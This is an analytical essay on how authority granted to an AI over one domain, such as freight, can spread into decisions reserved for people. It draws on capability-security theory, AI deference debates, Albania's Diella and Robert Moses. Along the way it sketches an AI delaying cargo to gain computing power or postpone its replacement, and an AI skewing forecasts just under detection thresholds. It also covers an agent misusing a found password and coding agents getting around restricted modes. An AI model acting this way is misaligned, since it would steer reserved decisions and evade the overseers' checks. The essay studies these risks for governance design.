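# How authority given to AI in one domain can spread to others

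## What it means to hand AI one domain and no more

In a delegation, one party (the principal) hands a task or a power to another (the delegate). The principal might be a company board or a parliament, and the delegate might be a person, a public body or an AI system. The mandate is the stated terms of what the delegate may decide and by what means. The domain is the subject matter those terms cover, such as freight or drug research. (Political scientists tend to call this the "scope" of power and use "domain" for the people whom the power affects.) A reserved decision is one the principal meant to keep from the delegate. For example, a city that hires a firm to run its buses may let the firm draw up the timetable but reserve decisions about fares.

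Some plans for advanced AI would have an AI system run one domain while people keep control of the rest. But control over one domain often brings influence over another, so an AI that never breaks the terms of its mandate may still become able to steer decisions reserved for people. This spread of influence is called leakage.

AI systems already do a good deal of work without help. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as writing a program, running it and fixing what fails. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating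 its own work*, OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, and the agents produce more than three days of research output for every human day. But more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours required human intervention, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. Researchers also still choose each task, whereas handing over a whole domain would mean that the AI chose the tasks too.

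If a government expects an AI to run its ports better than the port authority does, it has a reason to hand over the ports but no need to hand over the courts as well. A single domain also serves as a trial, because a ministry can compare the AI's record on shipping delays with its predecessor's before it hands over anything else. But people will find it easiest to hand over domains where results are easy to check, and success there is poor evidence of good judgment in domains where results are hard to check. Limiting the AI's authority also keeps larger choices open. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), an essay by the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, discusses giving AI very wide responsibility, including the design of its own successors. Even there, the stated aim is to preserve "option value" and to leave people in charge of long-run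 questions of value, such as how Earth should be governed.

### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes handing off trust to AI from handing off decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. You hand off trust when you put an AI in a position where it could do you serious harm if it chose to, so that you are relying on it not to. You hand off decisions when you let an AI decide autonomously, either formally or in practice. Even if a person still approves everything, the decisions have been handed off in practice if that person simply follows the AI's recommendations.

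People can hand off trust or decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer who lets a coding model write most of a codebase, and who would not notice a security hole the model had planted, has handed off trust. One who accepts every suggestion that isn't obviously insane has handed off decisions. Kokotajlo's large-scale example is a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour would need to study the vizier. A reader of the essay added a harder case, in which a president makes every decision personally but relies on briefings written by an AI. The reader thought this looked like "decision handoff in disguise".

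Handing off trust is different from handing off decisions. Suppose a nonprofit's board is hiring a chief executive. One candidate might lie, push rivals off the board and prove impossible to fire. Another might be honest and obey every order, yet have a different attitude to risk and take the organisation somewhere the board never wanted to go. The board could trust the second candidate and still be wise not to hire them. The two handoffs can also happen at different times. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's group, the AIs could plausibly take over from about September 2027, but for months afterwards executives and politicians go on arguing and issuing orders, which the AIs obey. Kokotajlo expects powerful actors to hand off trust too early and decisions too late.

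Giving an AI authority over a single domain is an attempt to delegate many decisions while extending only a little trust. An AI put in charge of freight, for example, makes decisions about freight freely, and the people who gave it that authority hope that the worst it could do is run freight badly.

Another reader objected that it is too hard to tell what counts as trust handoff. Kokotajlo's essay describes the hope that people might never hand off trust, because some scheme would have AIs watch each other. It also describes, as one extreme of handing off trust, a system in which diverse AIs from different companies all monitor one another and could do harm only by colluding. Those sound like the same arrangement. The reader pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet it seems odd to say that the shareholders have handed them trust. If almost any automated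 economy qualifies, nobody can say whether a prediction of trust handoff by a given date came true. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight there is, and how much power is concentrated in one AI rather than spread among many competing ones. Kokotajlo denied that the concepts are unfalsifiable but agreed that they are hard to measure, and asked for better terms.

I think the objection succeeds against trust handoff as a single event that happens on some date. It is weaker against a bounded mandate, because we can name the delegate and a reserved decision, then ask whether the delegate could bring that decision about. The comparison with employees helps here too, because dockers, signallers and truck drivers could halt a country's trade by stopping work together, but they would have to agree to do it, and most of them have good reasons not to. A single AI system that ran every port and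 railway could halt trade without anyone else's agreement.

Greenblatt and Stastny treat deference to AI as a matter of degree. At one end, which the field calls "control", people treat an AI as if it might be working against them and keep safeguards that would work even if it were. At the other end is full deference, where people rely on the AI for everything and those safeguards would no longer work. In between is partial deference. People might rely on AI in some domains where its work is hard to check and keep doing the work themselves in others, or they might defer on a list of tasks and keep the safeguards for the rest. For instance, if AIs were safe to rely on for everything except strategic choices, people could make those choices themselves until a later generation of AI was ready.

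The essay treats partial deference mostly as a stage before full deference. Greenblatt and Stastny think people should move to full deference once the AIs are good enough to keep improving their own alignment and judgment, since human thinking could quickly become too slow to compete. They also mostly assume that someone has separately dealt with AIs that scheme against their overseers. Partial deference is therefore less help than its name suggests to a principal who wants a lasting limit on an AI's authority, one that would hold even if the AI were hostile.

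### Three sample grants

Suppose a health ministry puts an AI in charge of drug research. The AI chooses which compounds to make, designs the experiments, books the laboratories and spends a fixed yearly budget. The ministry still decides which diseases to work on, whether to test a compound on people, and whether to release any finding that could help someone build a weapon.

Authority over economic management is harder to confine than authority over drug research, even though the boundary is as clear on paper. An AI might set interest rates and banks' reserve requirements and choose when to sell government bonds, while parliament keeps control of taxes, public spending, the inflation target and the rescue of failing banks. But the AI's decisions would constantly affect parliament's. When interest rates rise, new government borrowing costs more, and parliament has less to spend on everything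 else.

Logistics falls somewhere in between. In one version, a country's parliament gives an AI control of freight. The AI assigns berths at the ports, allots rail slots to goods trains and dispatches trucks, so it decides what moves, when, and by which route. It may not tax, police or legislate, so it cannot set a customs duty, search a container, fine a shipowner or change transport law. A private company built and maintains the system, and the transport minister's office operates it. The AI's permissions, meaning the things it is directly allowed to do, cover only the movement of cargo, but its effective authority may reach further because it also includes how other people will predictably respond.

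Domains differ in strategic weight, meaning how much else depends on them. Little depends on a city's library catalogue, but factories, shops and armies all depend on freight. The weight of research varies widely with its subject, so a grant of authority over "science" is too vague to assess. An AI that does drug research produces drugs, while an AI that does AI research helps design later AI systems, possibly including its own replacement.

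### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, unveiled Diella, an AI system with a digital avatar of a woman in traditional costume, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, described Albania as the first country to appoint an AI system to its cabinet. Diella's domain was public procurement, the state's buying from private firms. The news site Firstpost reported that responsibility for awarding public tenders would move "step-by-step" from individual ministries to the AI. Rama argued that this would remove favouritism and political interference.

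A week later Diella appeared on the screens in parliament. The speech included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," according to the German broadcaster DW. Opposition lawmakers banged on their desks, the session ended after 25 minutes, and the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, according to Fortune (2025).

Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers then asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of two presidential decrees that dealt with Diella. On 8 October 2026, the court rejected the request by a majority on jurisdictional grounds, in a decision whose text appears in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). The decrees gave a responsibility to one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule that the court could review. The lawmakers had no standing to raise a dispute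 between branches of government, and the case involved no actual constitutional office-holder whose appointment the court could examine. The court therefore did not rule on whether Diella's appointment was proper, and the decrees remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) noted. The judges did observe that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. In their full reasoning, which followed on 9 November, they classed Diella as an AI platform and not as an official or a constitutional body, according to the summary in JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026).

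The government's own account has also changed. On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement and a second AI, Gjoni, which is to work alongside Diella, as reported in *Pas “Diellës”, krijohet “Gjoni”, Rama* (2026). Technology would support every link in the process, but decisions would stay human, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a release from the government's Media and Information Agency that carries Rama's speech. In the speech, Rama said Diella would supervise the technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings, and the examination and evaluation of bids. Information about each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, would also pass through Diella. Most of this has not happened yet. Rama said the government was only now ready to start building the new electronic system. In another agency release, *Inteligjenca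 artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister gave the autumn of the following year, apparently 2027, as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

As of late 2026, Diella has a ministerial title but no public powers of its own, and the government does not describe it as awarding contracts. Its promised role has narrowed from awarding tenders to supervising the steps that lead up to an award. How much this reduces its influence will depend on the officials who sign. If they nearly always choose the bid that Diella's evaluation puts first, they will have handed off the decision in Kokotajlo's sense, regardless of the court's classification.

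### Who stands to gain

Leakage can give more power to the AI's developer or the official who operates it, as well as to the AI itself.

An AI running the freight system could use delays to pursue its own goals, such as getting more computing power or postponing its replacement. The company that built it could train it to favour certain shippers, or threaten to stop maintaining it while parliament debated a law the company disliked. The transport minister could order it to keep a hostile newspaper's imported newsprint waiting at the dock. In that last case the AI would need no goals of its own, because it would only be following orders.

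Albania's case partly illustrates the two human parties who could gain, but it doesn't prove that authority spread from one domain to another. The agency that developed Diella is under criminal investigation. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By August 2026 they had charged the director and deputy director, but nobody had been indicted. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case provides no evidence about whether the AI was misused. It is still a reason to examine a developer's interests separately from the system's behaviour.

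One of the contested decrees makes the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella, JavaNews.al reported. The original plan would have moved the power to award tenders from the separate ministries to a system under the prime minister. Power could shift between people in this way even if the AI worked exactly as advertised.

A safeguard against an AI gaining power can help a person gain it. Training the freight AI to obey its operator without exception would make it less likely to pursue its own goals, but the minister would also no longer need a harbour master willing to hold up the newsprint.

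## Permission, effective authority and a definition of leakage

Computer scientists studied a smaller version of this problem when they asked how much a program could do without breaking any rule of the machine it ran on. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) separates permission from authority. A program has permission to do something, such as open a file, if it can do it directly. Its authority includes every effect it can cause, either directly or through other programs it has permission to interact with.

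In their example, a program called Alice has permission to read /etc/passwd, a file that lists a Unix computer's users, and a program called Bob does not. Alice also has permission to send Bob messages, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob now has authority to read the file, although nobody has changed his permissions. His authority depends partly on the arrangement of permissions and partly on Alice's behaviour. If she stops forwarding the text, he loses his authority, even though every permission stays the same. Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction from work by Bishop and Snyder in the 1970s, and Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues proposed formal definitions in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

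The authority a task requires also depends on how you hand the task over. In Unix, the command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" copies one file into another. The cp program receives only the two names and has to find and open the files itself, so it must run with the power to read and write any file the user might have named. The command "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt" has the same result, but here the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) opens both files and passes cat the open connections. On ordinary systems cat still runs with all the user's authority, but a stricter system could limit cat to those two connections and the copy would still work.

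Principals have the same choice when they instruct an AI. "Get the vaccine to the coast by Friday" requires an AI with standing power over every train and berth it might need, whereas "use this train and this berth" requires power over only those two. But the principal then has to pick the train, which is the work it wanted to delegate. Wei and Xiong make a similar point in *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) about today's AI agents, whose needs depend on a plan they have not yet chosen.

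### Two bounds on authority

You can rarely predict exactly what Bob will end up able to do, but you can set an upper limit on it. Miller and Shapiro describe two such limits. An arrangement-only bound uses only the permissions, and assumes that anything that could pass along a permitted path might do so. If no chain of permissions connects Bob to the file, he will not get its contents by any route the system openly provides, but if a chain does exist, he might. A partially behavioural bound is tighter because it also uses what you know about how some of the parties act. If Alice's code forwards only the first line of the file, Bob's authority is limited to that line.

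Miller and Shapiro show why behaviour matters with an example in which nobody is hostile or careless. Alice wants to let Bob use a third program, Carol, but only for a while, so she gives him a program called a caretaker, which passes his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. Bob never has permission to contact Carol directly, so a list of everyone with permission to reach Carol would leave him out, even though he can use Carol through the caretaker. An arrangement-only bound instead overstates Bob's authority, because it includes the possibility that the caretaker will one day give him direct access to Carol, which Alice built it not to do.

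An arrangement-only bound is of little use to a government because it rules out almost nothing. The freight AI can send messages to the transport minister, the minister can speak in cabinet, and the cabinet can change almost anything. In practice, the AI's reach depends on how these people behave, such as whether the minister checks its claims and whether the cabinet has other advisers. But behaviour is a weaker guarantee than arrangement, and a minister's habits can slip within a few months, whereas Alice's code stays the same until someone rewrites it. Miller and Shapiro recommend arrangement-only reasoning about possible adversaries, and behavioural reasoning about things you have some confidence you understand. For freight, that means assuming the AI might do anything its permissions allow, and using evidence about behaviour only for the people around it.

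Permission and authority already differ in AI agents that write software. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 security-relevant outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and identifies which of them three coding agents could bring about under 13 configurations. One of the agents, OpenCode, has a Plan mode that restricts its ordinary file-editing tool and a Build mode that does not. OpenCode could bring about the same 537 outcomes in both modes, because in Plan mode it could still use the command line or pass the job to another agent. Gemini CLI's Plan mode also removed access to the command line, and the agent could bring about 76 outcomes in that mode, compared with 552 in its other modes.

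The third agent, Codex, could reach almost as many outcomes in its cautious modes (597) as with full access (599), but 279 of the 597 needed approval from the user or a reviewing model. The count assumes that approval is granted and doesn't measure how often reviewers refuse. A user who approves every request therefore gives the agent roughly as much authority as full access would.

### The confinement problem and the confused deputy

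Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, used the word "leak" for information. A customer runs someone else's program and wants to be sure the program cannot pass the customer's data to its owner. Even if files and messages are blocked, the program could encode the data in its bill, which the owner has to see, or vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program could read the slowdowns as a signal. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and the load a covert channel, because nobody meant the load to carry information. Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this "quite impractical". Lampson proposed instead that the customer determine everything that goes into such channels, much as a buyer can work out a bill from the seller's published prices. A less strict option was to accept some leakage and cap how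 much each covert channel could carry. Like the bill, a freight timetable is something the principal can't do without, and it reaches people who never deal with the AI. But if the principal determined the whole timetable in advance, there would be nothing left to delegate to the AI.

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), told a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records. Hardy argued that the code that saved the notes was correct when written and became wrong only when someone gave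 the compiler the extra permission. The compiler acted with authority from both the user and the company and had no way to keep the two apart. Hardy preferred a solution like the cat command, in which the user hands over direct access to a file instead of its name. *Capabilities* (2023), a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, describes the story in Miller's terms. The user had authority over the billing file without permission, which amounted to a leakage of access rights.

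An AI agent can be a confused deputy too. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who isn't allowed to open the salary database asks an agent that is, and the agent shows the employee the salaries. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" because they have no built-in way to tell an instruction from the text they are processing. Designers can therefore reduce the risk but cannot remove it. In all of these cases, the person who gains is the one making a request to the deputy. A shipper who learned how to word a booking could likewise gain through the freight AI without any help from its developer or operator.

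### Defining leakage

Let G be the decisions that the principal grants, P the delegate's permissions, and B the predictable behaviour of everyone else. The delegate's effective authority, E(P, B), is everything it can bring about by using its permissions, given how others will respond. Decisions outside G are reserved, and leakage is the part of E(P, B) that consists of steering them. A delegate can steer a decision if the result would shift toward whatever outcome the delegate wanted. If someone else directs the delegate, as the transport minister might direct the freight AI, that person's wishes count instead.

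For the freight AI, G and P cover only the movement of cargo, but B includes how bakers set prices when flour arrives late, how often the minister overrules the AI, and what a port town's mayor will do to keep trains coming to the town.

Leakage can grow while the mandate and the permissions stay the same. If the transport ministry lays off its planners, it will have nobody left to question the AI's advice, so B changes and E(P, B) grows. Leakage therefore differs from mission creep, in which the mandate widens.

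Influence counts as leakage only if it comes from the grant. The company that built the AI could lobby parliament before it had anything to do with freight, so only the extra influence it gets from being able to hint at port delays is leakage. Leakage also varies in degree. A delegate might raise the chance of a particular vote in parliament from 50% to 51%, or to 95%.

### If every act has side effects

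An obvious objection is that every useful grant of authority involves leakage, because it affects reserved decisions in some way. For example, freight affects prices, prices affect voters, and voters choose the government.

European judges have argued over a similar question. The European Central Bank has a mandate for monetary policy, while general economic policy belongs mainly to national governments. In 2012 the bank announced that it was ready to buy the bonds of certain euro area states. The European Court of Justice held in *Gauweiler and Others* (2015) that the plan was within the bank's mandate. It said that a monetary measure does not become economic policy "merely because it may have indirect effects" on the stability of the euro area. The court looked mainly at the measure's objectives, but also at its instruments.

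Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), was much stricter about a later programme, under which the bank and its national partners had bought more than two trillion euros of public debt. The purchases lowered governments' borrowing costs, caused losses for savers and kept firms in business that were no longer viable. The judges thought that a review which ignored such effects would let the bank "gradually expand its competences on its own authority". They required the bank to identify the effects and weigh them against its monetary aim, but did not require it to avoid them.

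Both courts were ruling on whether the bank had exceeded its mandate, but a body that stays within its mandate may still be able to steer reserved decisions. Under the 2012 plan, for example, the bank would buy a state's bonds only if the state complied fully with an economic adjustment programme under one of the eurozone's rescue funds. The European Court of Justice accepted that this might give governments more reason to comply. That is closer to steering than a general effect on the euro's stability, because it pushes governments towards particular policies. Formally, though, the programmes belonged to the rescue funds, so the bank was strengthening the incentive to follow policies that others had chosen. It would have had far more power to steer if it could have written the conditions itself.

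Affecting a decision is different from being able to steer it, and this answers the objection. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, gives the example of a man who is robbed when he takes out his wallet to give to a beggar. He helped to cause the robbery, because it wouldn't have happened if he hadn't taken out the wallet, but it would be strange to call this an exercise of his power. Abizadeh's test for whether someone has power over a possible outcome is whether it would come about if they favoured it. Leakage also requires that the outcome would change if the AI favoured something else. Otherwise, a freight AI that happened to favour what parliament was going to do anyway would count as steering parliament.

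In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) propose a way to measure something similar for online platforms. They define a firm's performative power as the largest effect that any available change to its predictions, for instance about which videos will earn money, could have on its users' data. The effect is the expected distance between each user's current data and their data after the change, averaged over all users. A video site has a lot of performative power if small changes to its ranking lead people to film different things. Competition reduces this power, and in the paper's model two firms offering perfect substitutes can end up with none.

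But performative power measures only how far a firm can move its users' habits, so a firm that could disrupt those habits would score highly even if it couldn't control where they settled. Hardt and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about how the firm measures its losses, that performative power puts an upper limit on how much the firm can gain by steering its users. A low score therefore rules out a large gain from steering, but a high score doesn't show that there is one. An arrangement-only bound is similar in that it can reliably rule a possibility out but can't confirm it.

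### Four test cases

Suppose the freight AI gives fertiliser trains priority over grain trains in October. Flour runs short, bread prices rise, and in November the government loses an election. The AI affected the election, but it had no ability to steer the result if every sensible schedule would have caused the shortage, or if nobody could have foreseen it. Now suppose it had two schedules that were equally good for freight, one causing a shortage before the vote and the other after it, and that voters reliably punish governments for expensive bread. Then the AI could have helped or hurt the government by its choice of schedule. That ability is leakage, even if the AI chose at random. The leak would usually be small, because a timetable is one of hundreds of influences on an election, but a small influence can decide a close one. The size of the leak depends on how much choice the mandate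 leaves the AI. An AI that has to use the cheapest schedule, by a formula that anyone can recompute, has very little ability to steer an election.

The leak is easier to see when the finance ministry always follows an AI's forecast. Each spring the AI predicts how much cargo will pass through the ports, and the ministry bases its budget on that number. The AI has no permission to set spending, but a higher forecast produces a bigger budget and a lower one produces cuts. Economists would say that the ministry keeps formal authority over the budget while the AI has much of the real authority. The main limit on the AI's influence is the chance of being caught. If honest forecasts are usually off by 3%, the AI could shift its forecast by 2% without anyone noticing, but an error of 20% would be noticed by the end of the year. Even this check can fail, because some forecasts change what they predict.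 If a low forecast leads the ministry to cut spending, the cuts can slow the economy and reduce cargo, which makes the forecast accurate.

A request from the principal itself is harder to classify. Suppose parliament wants to modernise transport law and asks the freight AI for a draft. The request gives the AI permission to write one, so the drafting isn't leakage. But passing the law is still a reserved decision. The AI has little ability to steer the result if members compare its draft with one from the ministry's lawyers and rewrite half of it. If they pass whatever it sends them, though, it can determine what the law says.

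Whether this is leakage also depends on why parliament asked the freight AI. If members chose it because running the network had given it data that nobody else had, its influence over the law comes from its control of freight and counts as leakage. If they would have asked any capable AI, parliament has made a separate delegation, which may be unwise but didn't result from the freight mandate.

In the last case, an agent working for the freight system finds a customs officer's password in a shared folder, logs in as the officer and releases a container. This is a breach of mandate, because the AI has no permission to make customs decisions. The computer accepted the password, but permission here means what the principal allows, and a computer may accept much more than that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a system whose technical access exceeds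 its authorization and one that influences a person who holds the right to decide.

Now suppose the agent doesn't use the password but asks the officer to release the container. The officer knows that the agent decides when the port gets its next trains, and agrees. The container still leaves the port, but the agent has stayed within its mandate, assuming that the mandate lets it talk to customs staff. Changing the password would stop the agent from logging in as the officer, but to stop the officer from agreeing, the principal would have to change the officer's reasons, perhaps by giving the port another way to get trains.

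### Poor performance and bad intentions

An AI that leaves fruit rotting on the docks is doing its job badly, but no authority has leaked. Lampson drew the same distinction for hired programs, which may fail to perform as advertised or may leak the customer's data. A customer who gets wrong results has evidence for a compensation claim, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. Similarly, in freight, late trains bring complaints, but nobody complains when a ministry gradually stops questioning a forecast.

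Good performance can make leakage worse, because the more accurate the forecasts are, the less reason the ministry has to keep its own forecasters. A trial that measured only shipping delays would miss this leakage, and a very successful trial might add to it.

Leakage is also separate from the problem of misaligned goals, where an AI wants things its principal would not approve of. Leakage concerns how much influence the AI has, regardless of how it would use that influence. A hostile AI that ran only a library catalogue could do limited harm. A freight AI whose goals exactly matched parliament's could still have a great deal of leakage, because reserved decisions would change if its goals changed or if someone else took control of it. The leakage would be less dangerous for as long as the AI's goals stayed good.

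So a principal can look for leakage without first working out what the AI wants. Similarly, Hardt and colleagues point out that an investigator can estimate a firm's performative power without knowing the firm's objectives. Someone can also hold power without wanting it. Abizadeh mentions John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Mill could refuse to use that power, but he could not get rid of it without a change in the law.

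Sometimes the delegate doesn't even need to act. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather whose men guess what he wants and do it before he says a word, and calls this kind of power "elicitory". A town's planners might treat a freight AI in much the same way. They know which roads the AI prefers for its trucks and want more trade, so they draw the new bypass to suit it. If the AI had preferred other roads, they would have put the bypass somewhere else. The AI never asked for the bypass, so an auditor who searched its messages for improper requests would find none.

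## Resources: which kinds of power keep their value outside the domain

An AI running a country's freight would need money, computers, staff and contracts with suppliers, and it could use some of these for other purposes. Money could pay for advertising and lawyers to help change a vote on school funding, but a locomotive would be of little use for that. A resource is fungible to the degree that it is useful outside its own domain. The more fungible the resources that come with a mandate, the more authority is likely to spread beyond it.

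### Baldwin and Art on fungibility

The political scientist David Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that a power resource has value only in a particular context. After the Vietnam War, many writers asked how such a powerful country could lose to such a weak one. Baldwin thought it was better to say that the loser "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker" than to give the common answer that the United States had enough power but lacked the will or skill to use it. He distrusted the common answer because it could excuse any failed prediction.

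On this view, you can't tell whether something is a power resource until you know who wants whom to do what. Uranium gave nobody any power before people had a use for it, and it is pointless to threaten a masochist with a beating. An asset can also become a liability. Baldwin pointed out that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose. A freight AI that held up food trains to win a vote on schools might well lose the vote and then its control of the trains.

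No resource converts into political influence as easily as money converts into goods in a market. The owner of an oilfield can sell it and buy a factory, but a government can't trade its nuclear deterrent for leadership of the developing world. Baldwin accepted that some political resources are more fungible than others. Money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises would rank near the top.

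Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, replied that military force spills over into other issues. A state that relies on another for protection has a reason to be accommodating about trade or finance, even if nobody mentions troops, and the protector can also link the issues on purpose. Some of this influence comes more from being needed than from owning weapons. Art also suggested that power is more fungible for powerful states than for weak ones. Baldwin answered in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and again in a later handbook chapter, *Power and International Relations*, that rich people can buy more than poor people, but a rich person's dollar is no more fungible than a poor person's. Fungibility concerns what you can do with a given amount of a resource, whereas Art's powerful states had more of it.

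Baldwin seems right about what the word means, but a principal also has to worry about how much of a resource the delegate has. Even if each dollar buys very little influence over parliament, a freight AI with a few billion dollars to spare could buy a lot. Limiting leakage therefore means limiting both the size of the delegate's holdings and how easily it can convert them.

The two also disagreed about whether anyone can measure power across domains. Art pointed out that state leaders do form a rough sense of one another's capabilities. Guzzini (2010), in the encyclopedia entries *Power analysis*, thinks this concedes a good deal, because it makes a resource's value depend on what the leaders agree to count. If so, a resource's fungibility can change after an AI has been granted authority. Computing power had little political use in 1990, and it becomes more useful as more work moves onto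 computers.

Baldwin proposed that analysts should assume a resource is specific to its context until they find evidence otherwise. That is sensible for an analyst explaining a war, who can correct a mistake later. It is riskier for a parliament deciding what to hand over, because it may find the evidence only after the delegate has used the resource. For cash and computing power, at least, parliament would do better to assume that the resource is useful in other contexts until it finds evidence otherwise.

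### Dominant goods and blocked exchanges

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the philosopher Michael Walzer calls a good dominant if having it lets people command a wide range of other goods. Dominance differs from monopoly, which concerns who holds the good. Walzer would accept some people having much more money than others, as long as it couldn't buy them public office or a lighter sentence, whereas many reformers want to break up monopolies, for instance by spreading money more evenly. Walzer calls a ban on such a purchase a blocked exchange, and lists fourteen things that money should not buy.

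One of Walzer's examples is close to a bounded mandate. In the 1880s George Pullman's company, which made railway sleeping cars, built a town for its workers in Illinois and owned all of it, including the houses. Walzer argues that owning a factory gives nobody the right to govern a town. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the property it didn't need for manufacturing, since its charter gave it no power to run a town. The order removed the source of the company's power over its tenants, which would have remained if the court had only told the company to be a better landlord.

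A principal can withhold a resource from an AI, or provide it and block particular uses. Blocking uses is harder, because people find substitutes. For example, a law against bribing a minister doesn't stop anyone from hiring the law firm where the minister's brother works.

### What each grant would yield

Of the resources that come with the three sample grants, cash is probably the easiest to put to use in other domains, followed by computing power, contracts, staff and physical assets.

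| Resource | Drug research | Economic management | Freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash surplus | Little under a fixed budget, unless the AI can license its discoveries | Interest on the central bank's assets, if the AI may keep it | Large, if the AI may charge for berths and rail slots |
| Computing power | Large, for simulating molecules | Moderate | Moderate |
| Contracts | Laboratories and chemical suppliers | Banks that trade government bonds | Builders, hauliers and fuel suppliers in every region |
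| Staff | Chemists and technicians | Economists and traders | Dispatchers, drivers and dockers |
| Physical assets | Laboratories and stocks of compounds | Few | Ports, depots and trucks |

Computing power comes second because the machines that simulate molecules can run almost any other program, such as one that writes to every member of parliament. Their owner can also rent them out, and an AI can use them to run more copies of itself.

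Contracts rank above staff because they create allies outside the organisation. A builder with a large port contract has a reason to defend whoever awarded it, and so do the builder's employees and their local representative. Staff can refuse work unrelated to their jobs, and they may not have the skills for it. A chemist, for example, may not be good at lobbying.

Physical assets rank last, but only while the delegate can't sell them or borrow against them. A depot it can mortgage is almost as useful as cash. The economic AI shows a different limit to the ranking, because it would own very little but its decisions would change the value of almost everything other people own.

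A ministry that wanted to keep an AI's authority over drug research from spreading to other domains would therefore do better to monitor the licensing income and the computers, because guarding the laboratory equipment would achieve little.

### Robert Moses and the Triborough Bridge Authority

In 1933 New York State set up a public corporation, the Triborough Bridge Authority, to build a group of linked bridges between Manhattan, Queens and the Bronx. The authority was supposed to sell bonds to pay for construction, repay them from tolls, then close down and hand the bridges to the city. Robert Moses, the city's parks commissioner, joined its board in 1934 and soon ran it. The bridges opened in 1936, and far more drivers used them than forecast.

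With so much toll money coming in, the authority could have repaid its debts early and closed. According to *The Power Broker* (1974), Robert Caro's biography of Moses, he avoided this by drafting amendments to the authority's founding law that let it issue new bonds in place of the old ones and take on further projects. The authority would continue to exist as long as it owed money. It also wrote its legal powers into its covenants, which were its promises to bondholders. The United States Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, so a later legislature would have trouble taking those powers back without the bondholders' consent. Caro writes that the legislators who passed the amendments didn't understand what they were giving away.

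The toll money gave Moses influence over decisions that belonged to elected officials. In the late 1930s the city wanted a tunnel from Brooklyn to the Battery, at the southern tip of Manhattan, but the separate authority in charge of tunnels didn't have the money. Moses offered to pay for the crossing if it was a bridge. Mayor Fiorello La Guardia had supported the tunnel but agreed to the bridge, despite strong objections from civic groups who thought it would ruin the harbour front. The decision was still formally the mayor's, but his only choice for the time being was between Moses's bridge and no crossing at all.

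The War Department blocked the bridge in 1939, saying an enemy could bring it down and cut off the Brooklyn Navy Yard. Toll money gave Moses no leverage over the department, which didn't need it. The city got a tunnel instead, but Moses gained control of it in 1946 when his authority merged with the tunnel authority.

Moses's other source of influence was the authority's contracts. The authority needed insurance, lawyers, banks and builders, and he could choose ones with political connections. In Caro's account, this spending bought him the support of party leaders, banks and construction unions, usually without anything a court would call a bribe. The spending worked because the people who made money from the authority also influenced other parts of the city's politics.

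Moses held many other posts, including ones in parks and slum clearance, so the tolls explain only part of his power. Some historians, including Kenneth Jackson, also think Caro exaggerates how much Moses changed the city, since other American cities built highways and cleared slums in the same years. That is a fair point about what New York would have looked like without him, but it is weaker evidence about who was making the decisions, and the authority's money clearly mattered in the dispute over the Battery crossing.

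Moses lost control of the authority in 1968. Governor Nelson Rockefeller wanted to use the toll surplus to support public transport, and the state placed the authority under a new body, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority. The bondholders had grounds to fight this in court, but their trustee was Chase Manhattan Bank, whose president was the governor's brother David, and the bank let the merger go ahead. Moses became a consultant with very little to do. The tolls have helped pay for the city's subways and buses ever since, so the money was as useful to the next owner as it had been to Moses.

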